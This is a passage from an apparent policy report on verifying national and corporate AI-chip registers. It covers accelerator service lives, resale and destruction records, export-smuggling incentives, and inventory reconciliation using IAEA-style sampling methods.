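| Alphabet | Generally six years | None in its 2025 annual report |
| Microsoft | Two to six years | Last extended in July 2022 |
| Oracle | Six years | Four to five in fiscal 2023; five to six in fiscal 2025 |
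| CoreWeave | Six years | Five to six in 2023 |

None of the six is known to have changed the useful life of its servers in 2026. Alphabet's *GOOG 10 Q Q2 2026* (2026) lists no such change. Microsoft extended the useful life of its data-centre and office buildings that year, from 15 years to 25, according to CFO Dive. Fastly, a much smaller internet infrastructure company, extended its server lives from five years to six, which reduced its net loss for the first quarter of 2026 by $3.3 million, according to Hudson Labs.

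Amazon's cut probably affected only a minority of its servers. Shortening the useful life of new equipment from six years to five raises its annual depreciation charge by a thirtieth of its cost (1/5 − 1/6), so an increase of $1.4 billion would correspond to about $42 billion of equipment. That is roughly a quarter of the $172.5 billion of servers and network equipment that Amazon (2026) reported for the end of 2025. The estimate is rough because the cut raises the charge more for older equipment and less for equipment bought partway through the year.

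### Why useful life is a poor forecast

Suppose Amazon bought a server in January 2021, when it depreciated servers over four years. A verifier relying on useful life would have expected Amazon to replace the server in January 2025. The 2022 change would have moved that date to January 2026, and the 2024 change to January 2027. If the 2025 cut applied to the server, the date would have moved back to January 2026. In that case, the forecast would have changed three times even if Amazon's plans for the server had stayed the same.

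The published useful lives also cover every kind of server. Sean compared five annual reports and found no separate line for GPUs in any of them. If 80% of a company's servers were ordinary machines that lasted 6.5 years and the other 20% held accelerators that lasted four, the average would be six years. A verifier who applied that average to the accelerators would estimate their replacement date two years too late. Microsoft's range of two to six years is too wide to give a useful date.

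US accounting rules base useful life on how each company expects to use its equipment, so two owners of identical hardware can lawfully choose different useful lives (National Law Review, *The Useful Lives of GPUs*, 2025). A company must be able to support its estimate, but a longer life raises its reported profit. Clapham observed in 2024 that even the most conservative finance chiefs felt pressure to match competitors that had lengthened their estimates.

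Accelerators often stay in use past the end of their depreciation schedules. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said in October 2026 that the company would probably keep using its GPUs for a while after they were fully depreciated (Feeley, 2026, *Millions Watched Zuckerberg Sip A Guinness. Nobody Heard What He Said Next*). Amazon's $172.5 billion total likewise includes the original cost of equipment it has fully depreciated.

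Owners can also move older accelerators from training to lighter work, such as running finished models for users. SiliconANGLE (2025) estimates that this can extend their life two to three times. Such a move would at most change the server or site listed for an accelerator in the declaration, so the owner would not report a departure.

Depreciation can start after delivery. In Alphabet's *GOOG 10 K 2025*, it begins when equipment is ready for its intended use, so racks that spend a year in a warehouse waiting for electricity might leave service a year later than their purchase date suggests.

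### What early-retirement charges reveal

A company that decides to retire equipment before the end of its useful life has to charge the remaining cost sooner. This charge is better evidence of replacement dates than a useful life is, because it follows a decision about particular machines. In 2024, Amazon decided to retire some servers and network equipment early. According to the filing Clapham quotes, it recorded about $920 million of accelerated depreciation and related charges in the last quarter of that year and expected about $600 million more in 2025.

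The two charges total $1.52 billion. If half the cost of the retired equipment had not yet been depreciated, Amazon had originally paid about $3 billion for it, or 2.7% of the $113.2 billion of servers and network equipment it reported for the end of 2024. If only a quarter remained, the original cost and the percentage would both double.

Amazon did not disclose how many of the retired machines contained accelerators. It blamed the pace of change in AI, but the machines were probably not its A100 servers. Goedecke reports in *AI GPUs probably live longer than three years* that the head of AWS, Amazon's cloud division, claimed in February 2026 that AWS had never retired an A100 server. The charge may have come from older accelerators, ordinary servers or network equipment, so a verifier shouldn't assume that thousands of AI chips were retired.

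A verifier could still use the charge as an early warning. Amazon expected to keep depreciating the equipment in 2025, so some of it was probably still in use when the company announced its decision. A verifier could have asked for a list of the affected accelerators and checked that later change reports recorded their removal. A planned sale can give a similar warning. Alphabet, for example, stops depreciating assets once it classifies them as held for sale.

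The stock equation also works in dollars:

retirements = opening cost + purchases − closing cost

Amazon's total for servers and network equipment rose from $113.2 billion to $172.5 billion during 2025. If Amazon had bought $65 billion of this equipment that year, it would have retired about $5.7 billion at original cost. Amazon's published table doesn't separate purchases from retirements, but the company could give a verifier the missing figure.

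### The dispute over service life

The investor Michael Burry argues that large technology companies depreciate their hardware over too many years, and that replacement every two to three years is more realistic. *How Old Are Meta's AI Chips?* (Rajgopal, 2026) reports his estimate that the largest companies will understate their depreciation by about $176 billion from 2026 to 2028. Nvidia replied that its customers depreciate the hardware over four to six years, based on how long it lasts and how much they use it.

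Burry's argument is about how long an accelerator is worth running (its economic life). Little evidence supports the separate claim that GPUs physically last "three years at most" under heavy load. Goedecke traced it to an anonymous Google architect quoted by an anonymous investor on Twitter. The quotation apparently came from a service that pays company insiders for interviews, which gives them a reason to sound certain. Even if 5% of accelerators failed permanently each year, which is the top of the range estimated earlier, 86% would survive for three years (0.95³).

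The AWS statement is better evidence. AWS began renting out A100s in 2020, so its oldest A100 servers were five or six years old when its chief executive spoke. But AWS may have replaced many of the modules inside those servers without retiring the servers themselves. Goedecke adds that it could have been drawing on a stock of unused A100s.

Amin Vahdat, Google's chief technologist for AI infrastructure, has also said that Google TPUs seven and eight years old were still running at 100% utilisation, according to BGR's *The Reason Why Data Center GPUs Have Such Short Lifespans*. His statement shows that some TPUs last that long, but not how many of the original ones Google has already removed.

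Cloud companies also announce when they stop renting out an old model. Zeoli (2026), in *How Long Does a GPU Last?*, reports that Google Cloud closed its last P100 service in September 2026, nine years after the chip's launch. Microsoft Azure retired the V100 after eight years, and both companies had retired the older K80 after about seven. These ages are counted from launch, so a V100 that Azure bought two years later would have been six years old at retirement. The companies may have kept some retired chips for internal work.

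The two sides disagree partly because they count costs differently. Chris Brightman of the investment firm Research Affiliates puts the economic life of AI hardware at about three years. Tully (2026), in *The hidden menace behind Big Tech's AI arms race*, reports his figures for an H100, which earns $36,000 in its second year and loses over $4,400 in its fourth. Brightman's test of economic life includes the purchase price and the cost of capital. Zeoli leaves these out and calculates what an older H100 earns after running costs, at a rent of $2.35 an hour:

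($2.35 − $0.40) × 6,132 hours = about $12,000 a year

Zeoli's calculation is a better guide to retirement dates than Brightman's, because an owner deciding whether to retire an H100 has already paid for it. Brightman's is more useful for deciding whether to buy one. Rents on one-year H100 contracts rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 the following March, though rents can also fall. In August 2026 CoreWeave signed a contract to rent out A100s until 2029.

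A shortage of electricity is a stronger reason to retire accelerators early. Goedecke cites a claim that Nvidia's newer B100 uses twice as much power as an A100 but does five times as much work. An owner that can't get more power could therefore do 2.5 times as much work by replacing A100s that still run well. An owner with new racks waiting in a warehouse would have even more reason, if its buildings could cool them.

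For H100s, an average service life of five to eight years seems most likely, but the verifier should also test a three-year life because some owners may be short of power and replace their chips sooner. No large group of H100s has yet reached five years, so this range is based on older chip models.

### Predicting a wave from purchase years

To forecast retirements, the verifier needs to know how many accelerators the operator bought each year and has to assume what share it retires at each age:

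retirements in year *y* = sum over all ages *a* of [purchases in year (*y* − *a*) × share retired at age *a*]

Suppose the example operator installed 60,000 of its H100s in 2023 and 44,000 in 2024, including spares. It retires half of each year's purchases at the average service life, a quarter one year earlier and a quarter one year later. If the average is six years, retirements in 2029 would be:

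60,000 × 0.5 + 44,000 × 0.25 = 41,000

| Average service life | 15,000 retire in | 41,000 retire in | 37,000 retire in | 11,000 retire in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three years | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
| Five years | 2027 | 2028 | 2029 | 2030 |
| Six years | 2028 | 2029 | 2030 | 2031 |
| Eight years | 2030 | 2031 | 2032 | 2033 |

In the peak year, about 112 H100s a day would leave, compared with at most 14 a day from permanent failures. The calculation should use the server's age, because the operator will probably retire a whole server at once, including any newer modules the maker installed as replacements.

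If the three-year estimate is right, the operator should have reported 56,000 retirements by the end of 2026. If it has reported none, inspectors should check whether the oldest accelerators are still there. If they are, the verifier can rule out a three-year life for this operator's accelerators. If some are missing, the operator has failed to report their removal.

Knowing the purchase years also reduces the number of checks an inspection needs. If 4,000 of the H100s bought in 2023 had been secretly removed, 57 random checks among that year's entries would give a 98% chance of finding at least one missing, compared with the 100 checks needed across the whole list.

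If the operator reported an early wave of departures, such as 30,000 in 2026 after three years or less, the verifier should also ask why and find out where the accelerators went. The operator might have a good reason, such as a shortage of power.

The site's power supply provides another check. At 10 kilowatts per eight-module server, retiring 41,000 H100s would free about 51 megawatts, enough for roughly 360 GB300 racks at full load. If the site were already using all its power, an operator installing that many racks would have to switch off or remove many of the H100s, so a declaration that still listed them all as installed and running would be wrong.

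Most large fleets are growing, which makes retirements less noticeable. Zeoli calculates that when a fleet grows by 50% a year, 61% of its GPUs are no more than two years old, compared with 33% in a fleet of constant size. If every accelerator leaves after *L* years and purchases grow at a rate *g*, the share of the fleet that retires each year is:

*g* ÷ [(1 + *g*) × ((1 + *g*)^*L* − 1)]

For a fleet of constant size, the share is simply 1/*L*.

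| Service life | Share retired each year, constant fleet | Share retired each year, 50% annual growth |
|---|---|---|
| Three years | 33% | 14% |
| Five years | 20% | 5.1% |
| Six years | 17% | 3.2% |
| Eight years | 13% | 1.4% |

With a six-year life and 50% growth, planned retirements would fall within the 1% to 5% range for permanent failures. The verifier couldn't tell retirements from failures just by counting departures and would need the reason for each one. With a three-year life, retirements would be far more common than failures, even in a growing fleet. A few years of change reports from several operators could therefore settle much of the dispute between Burry and Nvidia.

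Outsiders rarely have the purchase figures this method needs. Rajgopal had to estimate Meta's fleet from public data, and chose Meta partly because it had disclosed more about its chip counts than its rivals. He wants Meta to publish a fleet table that investors could audit, which a verifier could also use. A new US accounting standard will require companies to report depreciation separately from other expenses, but according to Mint's *Big Tech accounting creates a blind spot in the AI boom*, it won't take effect for most companies until 2028. Even then, the depreciation figures would not show how many accelerators a company owns.

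The operator's internal asset records should be much more useful, since a company has to know when each purchase entered service in order to depreciate it. The verifier should ask how many accelerators of each type entered service each year, then revise the assumed service life as it receives data on actual retirements.

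## Recording resale, scrapping and destruction

An accelerator may have years of useful life left when its first owner no longer wants it. The owner can move it to less demanding work, trade it in to a server maker, sell it through a broker or an asset-disposal firm, strip it for parts or shred it.

| What happens next | What the owner reports | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Lighter work at the same company | New server or site, if either changes | The list still gives the old site |
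| Trade-in | Sale to the server maker | The server maker resells it without ever listing it |
| Sale through a broker or asset-disposal firm | Sale, with the broker and final buyer | The trail ends at the broker |
| Stripping for parts | Nothing leaves the list until someone destroys the die | Someone puts the die on another board |
| Shredding | Destruction, with a certificate | Someone shreds a dead unit and keeps the working one |

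Owners can lose track of equipment they hand over for disposal. Compute Law Blog recounts that in 2016 the bank Morgan Stanley closed two data centres and, to save about $100,000, gave the old equipment to a moving company with no experience of destroying data. The movers sold about 4,900 devices through intermediaries. The bank learned of this in 2017, when a buyer in Oklahoma found customers' data on drives from an auction. Later audits found 42 more servers missing from a separate hardware refresh. The bank had no system for tracking who held the equipment, so a declaration covering it would have been wrong without any intent to deceive.

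### The used market in 2025 and 2026

Public evidence about used accelerators is thin, and much of it comes from companies that profit from the trade. In July 2026 Compute Exchange, a marketplace for reserved GPU capacity, began matching buyers and sellers of used hardware, mainly H100s and A100s. According to SiliconANGLE's *Compute Exchange opens secondary market for used Nvidia H100 and A100 GPUs* (2026), the company had received requests from AI start-ups, cloud providers and other businesses for anything from hundreds to tens of thousands of GPUs. These requests may not have led to sales, and there is no known public count of how many accelerators change hands.

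Tom's Hardware's *IT vendor lists massive $60 million AI supercomputer on eBay* describes one very large public offer of 9,600 A100s in 300 racks, with processors and other equipment, for $59.7 million. The listing later ended, but Mint's *IT hardware reseller lists GPUs from decommissioned Nvidia supercomputer on eBay* found no confirmed sale.

Published prices for the A100 vary widely. *The Rise of Refurbished GPUs* (2026), an article by the hardware dealer Standard Mobile Company, gives a low range without citing data. At least some of the prices on *The market behind AI hardware*, the home page of the trading site Stoa, are illustrative. James's *China black market Nvidia prices rocket in wake of smuggling crackdown* (2026) reports that A100 servers about five years old had tripled in price in China by June 2026, to as much as $82,000.

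| Source | Accelerator | Price of one |
|---|---|---|
| Tom's Hardware, rough estimate for the eBay lot | A100, 40 GB | $2,500 |
| Standard Mobile Company, April 2026 | A100, memory not specified | $2,800 to $4,500 |
| Compute Law Blog, early 2026 | A100, 40 GB | $8,000 to $12,000 |
| Compute Law Blog, early 2026 | A100, 80 GB | $12,000 to $18,000 |
| Stoa, undated | A100, 80 GB | $9,490 |
| James, China, June 2026 | A100, if the server holds eight | up to about $10,250 |
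| Compute Law Blog, late 2025 | H100 | mid-$20,000s |
| Stoa, undated | H100 | $25,860 |

For the 40 GB A100 alone, the highest price is almost five times the lowest. Condition, quantity and region probably explain part of the gap. Stoa also complains that traders still rely on private quotes and out-of-date lists, though it has a commercial interest in saying so.

Estimates of volume are even weaker. Standard Mobile Company values the GPUs that AI upgrades displaced in 2025 and 2026 at $4.2 billion. That would be 930,000 to 1.5 million A100s at the company's own prices, or 168,000 H100s at $25,000 each. The company also claims that the largest technology companies are retiring GPU clusters barely two years old. This is hard to reconcile with the AWS chief executive's statement in February 2026 that AWS had never retired an A100 server.

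Even rough prices help a verifier judge whether a report is plausible. An operator that reports shredding 1,000 working H100s is claiming to have destroyed about $25 million of saleable equipment, and the verifier should ask why. The same claim about 1,000 failed A100s would need much less explanation.

### Matching entries by seller, broker and buyer

A resale record should follow the rule for repairs, under which the sender keeps declaring an accelerator until the recipient confirms its arrival. Suppose the example operator sells 1,500 H100s. By the next business day, it reports each die identifier, the buyer, the destination and the shipping date. The buyer has ten days after delivery to read the die identifiers and file matching entries, which close the operator's entries. If the buyer confirms only 1,490, the other ten stay on the operator's list and the verifier knows whom to ask.

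A broker that takes delivery should declare the accelerators like any other holder, even if it keeps them for only a day. A broker that only introduces the buyer and seller should instead report the deal, naming both parties and listing the die identifiers. The verifier can then compare the broker's report with the buyer's and seller's records.

| Seller reports | Broker reports | Buyer reports | Likely explanation |
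|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | No | The buyer is late, too small to declare or hiding the accelerators |
| Yes | No | Yes | The broker has broken its duty to report |
| No | Yes | Yes | The seller's declaration is out of date |
| Yes | No | No | The sale may be false, and the seller may still have the accelerators |

Marketplaces could provide these reports fairly cheaply. Compute Exchange (2026) announced that it uses a testing service called SiliconMark to check GPUs' quality and condition before a sale. Such a test could probably record each GPU's identifier too. Informal brokers would be harder to supervise, and even honest ones might not want to reveal their customers. The verifier could keep the reports confidential, or use the encrypted comparison described for warranty records.

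### Checks before and after an export

In the United States, a used accelerator needs the same export licence as a new one. Thubron, in *Nvidia's banned AI servers are selling for $1.1 million*, cites Commerce Department guidance that sellers also need a licence if the buyer's headquarters or parent company is in a restricted country, even if the buyer's address is elsewhere. A broker that shipped H100s to a Singapore company without checking who owned it could therefore break the law.

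The sale report for an export should name the buyer's parent company, the site where the accelerators will run and the licence or exception the seller relied on. The buyer should also agree to report any later sale before shipping. Because smugglers often import accelerators legally and then close the importing company, the verifier should visit some buyers a few months after delivery and read a sample of dies.

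Buyers in China pay enough to make these checks necessary. Thubron puts the price of an eight-GPU B300 server there at about $1.1 million, compared with about $400,000 in the United States. Ferreira (2026), in *Export-banned Nvidia Blackwell B300 servers are openly for sale in China*, gives prices of up to $3.4 million in late November. At the lower Chinese price, a smuggler who paid the US price would make $700,000 on each server. The maximum civil penalty is about $370,000 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater, so it could reach $2.2 million. If the fine were the only punishment, smuggling would still pay unless the chance of being caught was at least:

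$0.7 million ÷ $2.2 million = 32%

Criminal penalties, which include up to 20 years in prison, increase the risk. But a shell company that no longer exists can't pay a fine, which is another reason to require reports from the seller and the broker too.

### Selling in lots too small to register

The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues sets a threshold of 16 H100s, which applies to both computing capacity and memory. An operator could therefore lawfully sell accelerators in lots small enough that no buyer has to register. If it sold 1,000 H100s to 125 buyers in lots of eight, someone could then buy them all and recombine them.

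At the training speed Scher and colleagues assume, eight H100s would take about four years to reach the draft's limit of 10²⁴ operations, while the reassembled group of 1,000 would take 12 days.

The racks on eBay would have been easy to divide in this way. Each contained 32 A100s with 40 GB of memory:

memory: 32 × 40 GB = 1,280 GB, the same as 16 H100s

capacity: 32 × 312 ÷ 989 = 10.1 H100-equivalents

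The A100's peak speed at 16-bit precision is 312 trillion operations a second. One rack is exactly at the memory limit and does not exceed it. If 300 unconnected buyers had taken one rack each, accelerators with the combined capacity of about 3,000 H100s could have stayed off the register. The memory limit does make the rule stricter than the one in *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, another version of the draft, which limits only capacity and would let each buyer have 50 of these A100s.

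The draft by Scher and colleagues requires notice and approval for any planned transfer of AI chips, and a separate article forbids sales that the technical body hasn't authorised and tracked. Read literally, these rules would prevent anyone from secretly gathering the lots. In their commentary, however, Scher and colleagues say they chose not to require formal registration of every small sale. States would instead make reasonable efforts to monitor sales above one H100-equivalent and to notice when someone assembles a new cluster.

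The commentary is probably a better guide than the draft's literal text to how the rules would work. The draft's definition of an AI chip can include hardware that people have repurposed for AI, so a literal reading might require someone selling a gaming card to give two weeks' notice. The draft also forbids states from breaking up clusters to evade the rules, but an operator clearing out old servers has an ordinary commercial reason to sell them one at a time.

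Scher and colleagues give two reasons for the lighter approach. They expect few loose chips to be unaccounted for once states have catalogued every cluster, and they think whistleblowers would help expose new clusters. The first reason is sound when the register is new but weakens as accelerators age. In the six-year forecast, the example operator retires 41,000 H100s in its peak year. If it sold a tenth of them in small lots, that one operator would add 4,100 loose accelerators.

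### Testing whether states would notice

Whether monitoring works depends on how the collector buys. Suppose a state has the same independent chance, *q*, of noticing each of the 125 resales. Buying eight H100s is lawful and unremarkable, so the state becomes suspicious only when it sees the same company buy three lots, or 24 H100s. If one company buys all the lots, the chance of this is:

P(at least 3 noticed) = 1 − (1 − *q*)^125 − 125*q*(1 − *q*)^124 − 7,750*q*²(1 − *q*)^123

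| How the collector buys | Chance of noticing each resale | Chance that one buyer visibly exceeds 16 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| One company buys every lot | 1% | 13% |
| One company buys every lot | 5% | 95% |
| Ten shell companies buy 12 or 13 lots each | 5% | 20% |
| 63 shell companies buy no more than two lots each | Any | 0% |

Monitoring sales would therefore probably catch a collector who used one name, even if the state noticed only one resale in 20. If the collector used 63 shell companies, none of them would exceed the limit on paper. The state would have to discover that the companies had the same owner or find the assembled cluster. At the earlier estimate of 10 kilowatts per server, the cluster would draw only 1.25 megawatts, and Scher and colleagues are unsure whether intelligence services could find one of that size.

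A better rule would keep an accelerator on the register for life once a large holder had declared it. Someone who bought eight used H100s would file one line for each chip on arrival and another when selling or scrapping it, but would not have to send regular updates. The rule would not cover gaming cards, and it would cover new accelerators sold directly to small buyers only if the maker had to declare them first.

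The verifier would then have names and addresses to check. If a collector had quietly gathered a quarter of the 125 lots, visits to ten of the registered buyers would have about a 94% chance of finding at least one lot missing:

1 − 0.75^10 = 0.94

Small companies would have to accept occasional visits, which is a burden. But without their entries, a verifier would have no list for choosing which companies to visit.

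### What destruction must achieve

Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, accelerators that nobody wants to buy stay on the register and count as working until the technical body certifies their destruction. Owners may not destroy chips without oversight, and nobody may salvage or resell components without permission. An annex that has not yet been written would set out the details of destruction.

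Counting broken accelerators as working overstates an operator's capacity, but perhaps not by much. *Chip Failures, GPU-Weighted* reports that Nvidia can salvage about 60 of every 100 returned units. At that rate, around 540 of the example operator's 900 failed H100s might work again.

Existing disposal standards are designed to destroy data. Compute Law Blog summarises three levels in guidelines from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. The lowest, "Clear", covers methods such as overwriting, and "Purge" makes data unrecoverable even in a laboratory. An accelerator can still work after either, so a certificate of data erasure doesn't prove that the accelerator has been destroyed. Only "Destroy", which means shredding, disintegrating or incinerating the equipment, comes close to what a chip register needs.

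Even shredding can leave a die intact if the pieces are too large. An H100's die has an area of about 814 square millimetres, so a square die of that size would be about 29 millimetres across. A shredder that cuts to 30 or 40 millimetres might leave some dies whole, and a skilled repairer could try to put one in a new package. The annex should therefore specify a maximum fragment size, perhaps 10 millimetres, or require melting. Drilling through every die would also stop the accelerator from computing, but the memory beside the die might survive.

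The other requirement is to show which accelerator someone destroyed, since fragments no longer have a readable identifier. For working accelerators, the procedure could be:

1. The operator reads every die identifier before removing the accelerators from their servers.
2. Inspectors test a random sample, then seal all the accelerators in crates.
3. At the destruction site, inspectors or cameras confirm that the seals are intact and record the crates being emptied into the shredder.
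4. The technical body compares the count with the list, issues a certificate with the die identifiers, method, date and witnesses, and closes the entries.

Suppose an operator has 10,000 H100s to destroy and has swapped 500 of them for dead ones to keep the working units. Testing 90 at random would have a 99% chance of finding at least one replacement (1 − 0.95^90).

This test doesn't work for accelerators that had already failed. Inspectors would have to rely on board numbers and failure reports, and send a few units to a laboratory. The ban on unauthorised salvage is useful here because cheats could otherwise freely buy dead accelerators as decoys, and repair shops could buy them for their dies. The technical body could still allow owners to sell fans, heat sinks and other parts that can't compute.

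American waste records may not help much. Owners must track hazardous waste until its final disposal, but Compute Law Blog notes that shredded circuit boards sent for recycling are exempt if they meet certain storage and content conditions. There might therefore be no official record of shredded accelerators after the certificate.

### Inspectors, cameras or a waiting period

Baker suggests sending unwanted chips to declared "elimination facilities". The main risk is that someone falsely reports melting chips and diverts them instead. To detect this, inspectors could watch the destruction, or unattended equipment could record it. Alternatively, Baker suggests a compulsory storage period before elimination, long enough for the chips to become unusable or obsolete, so that any diverted afterwards would be of little use.

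Recent prices make it doubtful that a short wait would be enough. Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* cites figures from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz showing that H100 rents had risen 35% since January 2026. Rents for A100s, then six years old, had also increased. The firm invests in AI companies, which may bias its figures, but A100 prices in China have also risen. Cloud companies kept renting out three older models for seven to nine years after launch. If H100s follow that pattern, they will remain in demand until between 2029 and 2031, and a shortage could extend this.

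An agreement like the one Scher and colleagues propose would make waiting even less effective, because it would restrict research into faster and more efficient AI chips, so the H100 might never become obsolete. A working accelerator would also probably still be usable after a few years in storage.

| Option | Main cost | Waste | Chance of revival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Destruction with inspectors present | Travel and staff time | Any remaining working life | Very low, if inspectors first check which accelerators they have |
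| Destruction recorded by cameras | Equipment and reviewing footage | Any remaining working life | Low, but a camera can't recognise a decoy |
| Storage until obsolete | Space, seals and years of checks | Working life lost in storage | High while people still want the model |
| Sale to a declared holder | Matching entries and later checks | Very little | It stays in use, and on the register |

Destroying 10,000 working H100s would waste about $250 million at $25,000 each, and storing them for years would lose much of that value. An owner would normally prefer to sell, and the rules should allow this if the buyer declares the chips. Scher and colleagues considered destroying existing chips altogether, which would give other states more time to respond if one state broke the agreement, but they weren't convinced that this was worth losing the chips' legitimate uses.

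Destruction therefore makes most sense for failed accelerators and for models that no longer sell. Operators could keep these in sealed crates until they had enough to justify a visit from inspectors. The example operator would collect at most about 1,250 failed accelerators a quarter, even if the maker took none back, so one visit a quarter should be enough.

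## Reconciling the declared stock with a physical count

Even an operator that tries to report every change has to count its accelerators from time to time to find errors in its register. The records give the book stock, which is the number that should be present, and the count gives the physical stock. If the two differ, the operator has to find out which accelerators account for the difference.

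### A year's ledger

Suppose the example operator starts the year with 104,000 H100s, including spares, and buys and sells only H100s.

| Event | Change | Book stock |
|---|---|---|
| Opening stock | | 104,000 |
| 5,000 failed accelerators go to the maker | −5,000 | 99,000 |
| 4,800 replacements arrive | +4,800 | 103,800 |
| 1,000 failed accelerators go into storage | 0 | 103,800 |
| 10,000 accelerators are sold | −10,000 | 93,800 |
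| 12,000 accelerators are bought | +12,000 | 105,800 |
| 300 accelerators are destroyed | −300 | 105,500 |

The maker refunds the price of the 200 accelerators it doesn't replace. The 1,000 failed accelerators in storage stay on the books.

A count at the end of the year finds 105,100 accelerators. In its safeguards glossary, the IAEA (2022) calls the gap between book and physical stock "material unaccounted for":

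(opening stock + increases − decreases) − physical stock

(104,000 + 16,800 − 15,300) − 105,100 = 400

The operator traces 250 of the 400 missing accelerators to shipments it had not yet reported. It sent these H100s to buyers or to the maker in December, and the recipients confirm that they arrived. Recording these shipments lowers the book stock to 105,250. The other 150 accelerators, 0.14% of the stock, remain unexplained.

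The operator also compares die identifiers and finds no unlisted accelerators, so the gap is not the net result of larger errors.

Nuclear operators take their own physical inventory, and inspectors then verify it. The same division of work would suit chips. Software could read the identifiers of most running accelerators, while staff scanned the spares and failed units. The operator would need to log every move during the count, or it might count some accelerators twice and miss others.

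Inspectors could leave accelerators out of the count if they have stayed under seal since the last inspection. The IAEA does this with fuel in reactors that keep running through the year. If the core has stayed sealed since the last inspection, the agency doesn't examine the fuel until the core is next opened. Inspectors could apply this rule to sealed crates of spares, and perhaps to sealed racks in the middle of a long training job.

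### What 150 missing accelerators could do

The 150 missing H100s are a small share of the operator's stock but more than nine times the 16-H100 threshold in the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues. They would fill 19 servers and cost about $4.7 million at the 2025 price. At the training speed Scher and colleagues assume, they could reach 10²⁴ operations, the level at which the draft bans training, in about 78 days. An annual count might therefore not reveal the loss until months after someone had finished a banned training run.

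More frequent checks would reduce this delay. The IAEA carries out interim inspections between annual inventories to detect diversion in time. Scher and Thiergart also propose that inspectors install security cameras to make sure declared chips don't leave the data centre.

The missing accelerators' last recorded positions may help explain what happened. If 144 of them belonged to 18 complete servers, someone probably moved or sold whole machines. If they came from 150 different servers, the cause could be errors in recording warranty exchanges, though a thief might also take one module at a time.

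### A percentage limit or an absolute one

The rules could allow unexplained losses up to a percentage of each holder's stock or up to a fixed number of accelerators. A tolerance of 0.2% would allow the example operator to lose 210 H100s, so nobody would have to investigate its 150 unexplained losses. The same percentage would allow about 40,000 losses across the 20.2 million frontier AI chips that Epoch AI counted worldwide.

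A fixed limit of 16 H100-equivalents would require an inquiry into the 150, however large the operator was. But it would be too loose for small holders, because a company with 24 H100s could lose two-thirds of them without exceeding it.

Nuclear accounting uses percentages to describe how accurately a plant can measure its material. The IAEA expects a measurement uncertainty of 0.2% at uranium enrichment plants and 1% at plants that separate plutonium from spent fuel. But to judge whether a loss matters, the agency uses absolute amounts, such as 8 kg of plutonium, roughly the quantity from which someone might be able to make a bomb. At a plant that must account for 8,000 kg of plutonium, a 1% uncertainty would be 80 kg, ten times that amount.

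The better argument for some tolerance is that people make clerical mistakes, since measurement error can't explain a missing accelerator. The year's ledger required about 33,100 entries, and if one in 1,000 contained an error that nobody could later resolve, about 33 accelerators might remain unexplained. Treating every such error as a violation would produce many false accusations and give operators a reason to hide their mistakes.

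The operator should therefore report and try to trace every missing accelerator, but the verifier should open a formal inquiry only when unexplained losses exceed 16 H100-equivalents or 10% of the holder's stock, whichever is lower. For the company with 24 H100s, the third missing accelerator would trigger an inquiry. An honest operator with 100,000 might have many years in which it exceeds the limit, so exceeding it shouldn't count as proof of a violation.

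### Adding up small losses

An operator could stay below an annual limit by removing a few accelerators at a time. The IAEA calls this "protracted diversion", as opposed to "abrupt diversion", which means removing a large amount in one action. An operator that secretly sold 15 H100s a year would never exceed an annual limit of 16, but 75 would be gone after five years.

The normal way of closing the books makes such losses easy to forget. In nuclear accounting, the physical stock at the end of one period becomes the opening stock of the next. The example operator would start its second year with 105,100 H100s, and its books could balance at the end of that year even if nobody had found the missing 150.

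For this reason, the IAEA also adds up unaccounted-for material over several periods. It uses an algebraic sum, so a gain in one period cancels a loss in another. This is sensible for powders and liquids, because measurement errors can go in either direction, but it would be a mistake for accelerators. If an operator lost 150 H100s one year and found 150 unlisted ones the next, the sum would be zero, even though the operator would have two problems to explain.

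The running total for accelerators should fall only when someone finds a missing die or proves what happened to it. Suppose that in the second year the operator finds 60 of the missing H100s but loses 40 others:

150 − 60 + 40 = 130

The verifier should also add up losses across companies under common ownership, since ten subsidiaries could each lose 15 accelerators without any of them exceeding the limit. In an international agreement, it should keep a total for each state as well. Shavit warns that a government could make several firms each contribute a few chips to a secret training run, and suggests monitoring all owners as if they were one.

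### Checking a random sample

An operator that had secretly sold 150 H100s might still report that its count had found all 105,250. Inspectors could test this claim without a full recount by using the random serial number checks that Shavit and Baker propose. If the operator can produce a chosen accelerator and its serial number matches, the operator has not secretly resold it.

Inspectors could visit the data centre or, as Shavit suggests, have the operator send the chosen accelerators to a neutral site. Operators that don't want inspectors in their buildings might prefer the second option, and they could remove sensitive parts such as storage drives before sending the accelerators.

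If *M* of the *N* listed accelerators are missing and inspectors check *n* at random, the probability of choosing at least one missing accelerator is:

P = 1 − (1 − *M* ÷ *N*)^*n*

For the example operator, 1,615 checks would give a 90% chance:

1 − (1 − 150 ÷ 105,250)^1,615 = 0.90

The formula assumes that inspectors might choose the same accelerator twice. The IAEA uses a slightly different one that comes closer to sampling without repeats:

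*n* = *N* × (1 − β^(1 ÷ *M*))

Here β is the chance that the sample includes no missing accelerators. If inspectors want a 90% chance of choosing at least one, β is 0.1. The result is 1,604 checks. The table gives the number of checks needed for the example operator at the agency's three usual levels of detection.

| Missing accelerators | Checks for a 20% chance | Checks for a 50% chance | Checks for a 90% chance |
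|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 6 | 19 | 61 |
| 1,000 | 24 | 73 | 243 |
| 150 | 157 | 486 | 1,604 |
| 17 | 1,373 | 4,206 | 13,333 |

Shavit estimates that one inspector could check at least 1,000 chips a year. At that rate, 1,604 checks would take one inspector about 19 months, which is manageable for a team. Looking for 17 missing H100s, just above the draft agreement's threshold, would take one inspector more than 13 years at a single operator. For losses that small, a full count by software, with inspectors checking some of the results, would be more practical.

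The formulas also hold only if inspectors always recognise a missing accelerator. If decoys fooled them in one check out of five, inspectors would need about 2,000 checks to have a 90% chance of detecting the loss of 150 accelerators.

Inspectors can save effort by sampling high-risk groups separately. If all 150 missing accelerators were listed among 4,000 spares, checking 61 spares would give a 90% chance of revealing that at least one is missing. Inspectors should still check some of the installed accelerators, or the operator would learn to take accelerators from that group instead.

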